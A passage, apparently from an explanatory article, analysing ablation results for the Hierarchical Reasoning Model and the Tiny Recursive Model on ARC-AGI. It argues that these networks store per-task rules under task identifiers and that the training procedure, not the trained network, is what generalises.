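| Use up to 8 rounds of revision instead of 1 | Score doubles |
| Train only on the example pairs of the tasks in the test | 31% instead of 41% |

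HRM's hierarchical design therefore contributed little. Revision mattered much more, especially during training. A network trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single round, even when both had only one round in the test.

The last row of the table is the most informative about what HRM learned. HRM is trained on example pairs from the same tasks it is tested on, but not on the test answers. In the test, it receives only a new grid and the task's identification number. It must have stored the rule for each task in its weights under that number, so it can't be applied to a task whose number it has never trained on.

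The Tiny Recursive Model, a later and even smaller network, builds on HRM. ARC Prize reports that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with 7 million parameters. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) shows that its accuracy drops to zero when its task number is replaced with a blank or random one. Voting over 1,000 answers to altered versions of each task, a procedure outside the network, adds 10.75 percentage points over a single answer.

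The training procedure, rather than either trained network, is the general method for solving new puzzles of this kind. Given examples of a new task, it can adjust the weights until they contain a rule for that task, but someone has to run it again for each new task.
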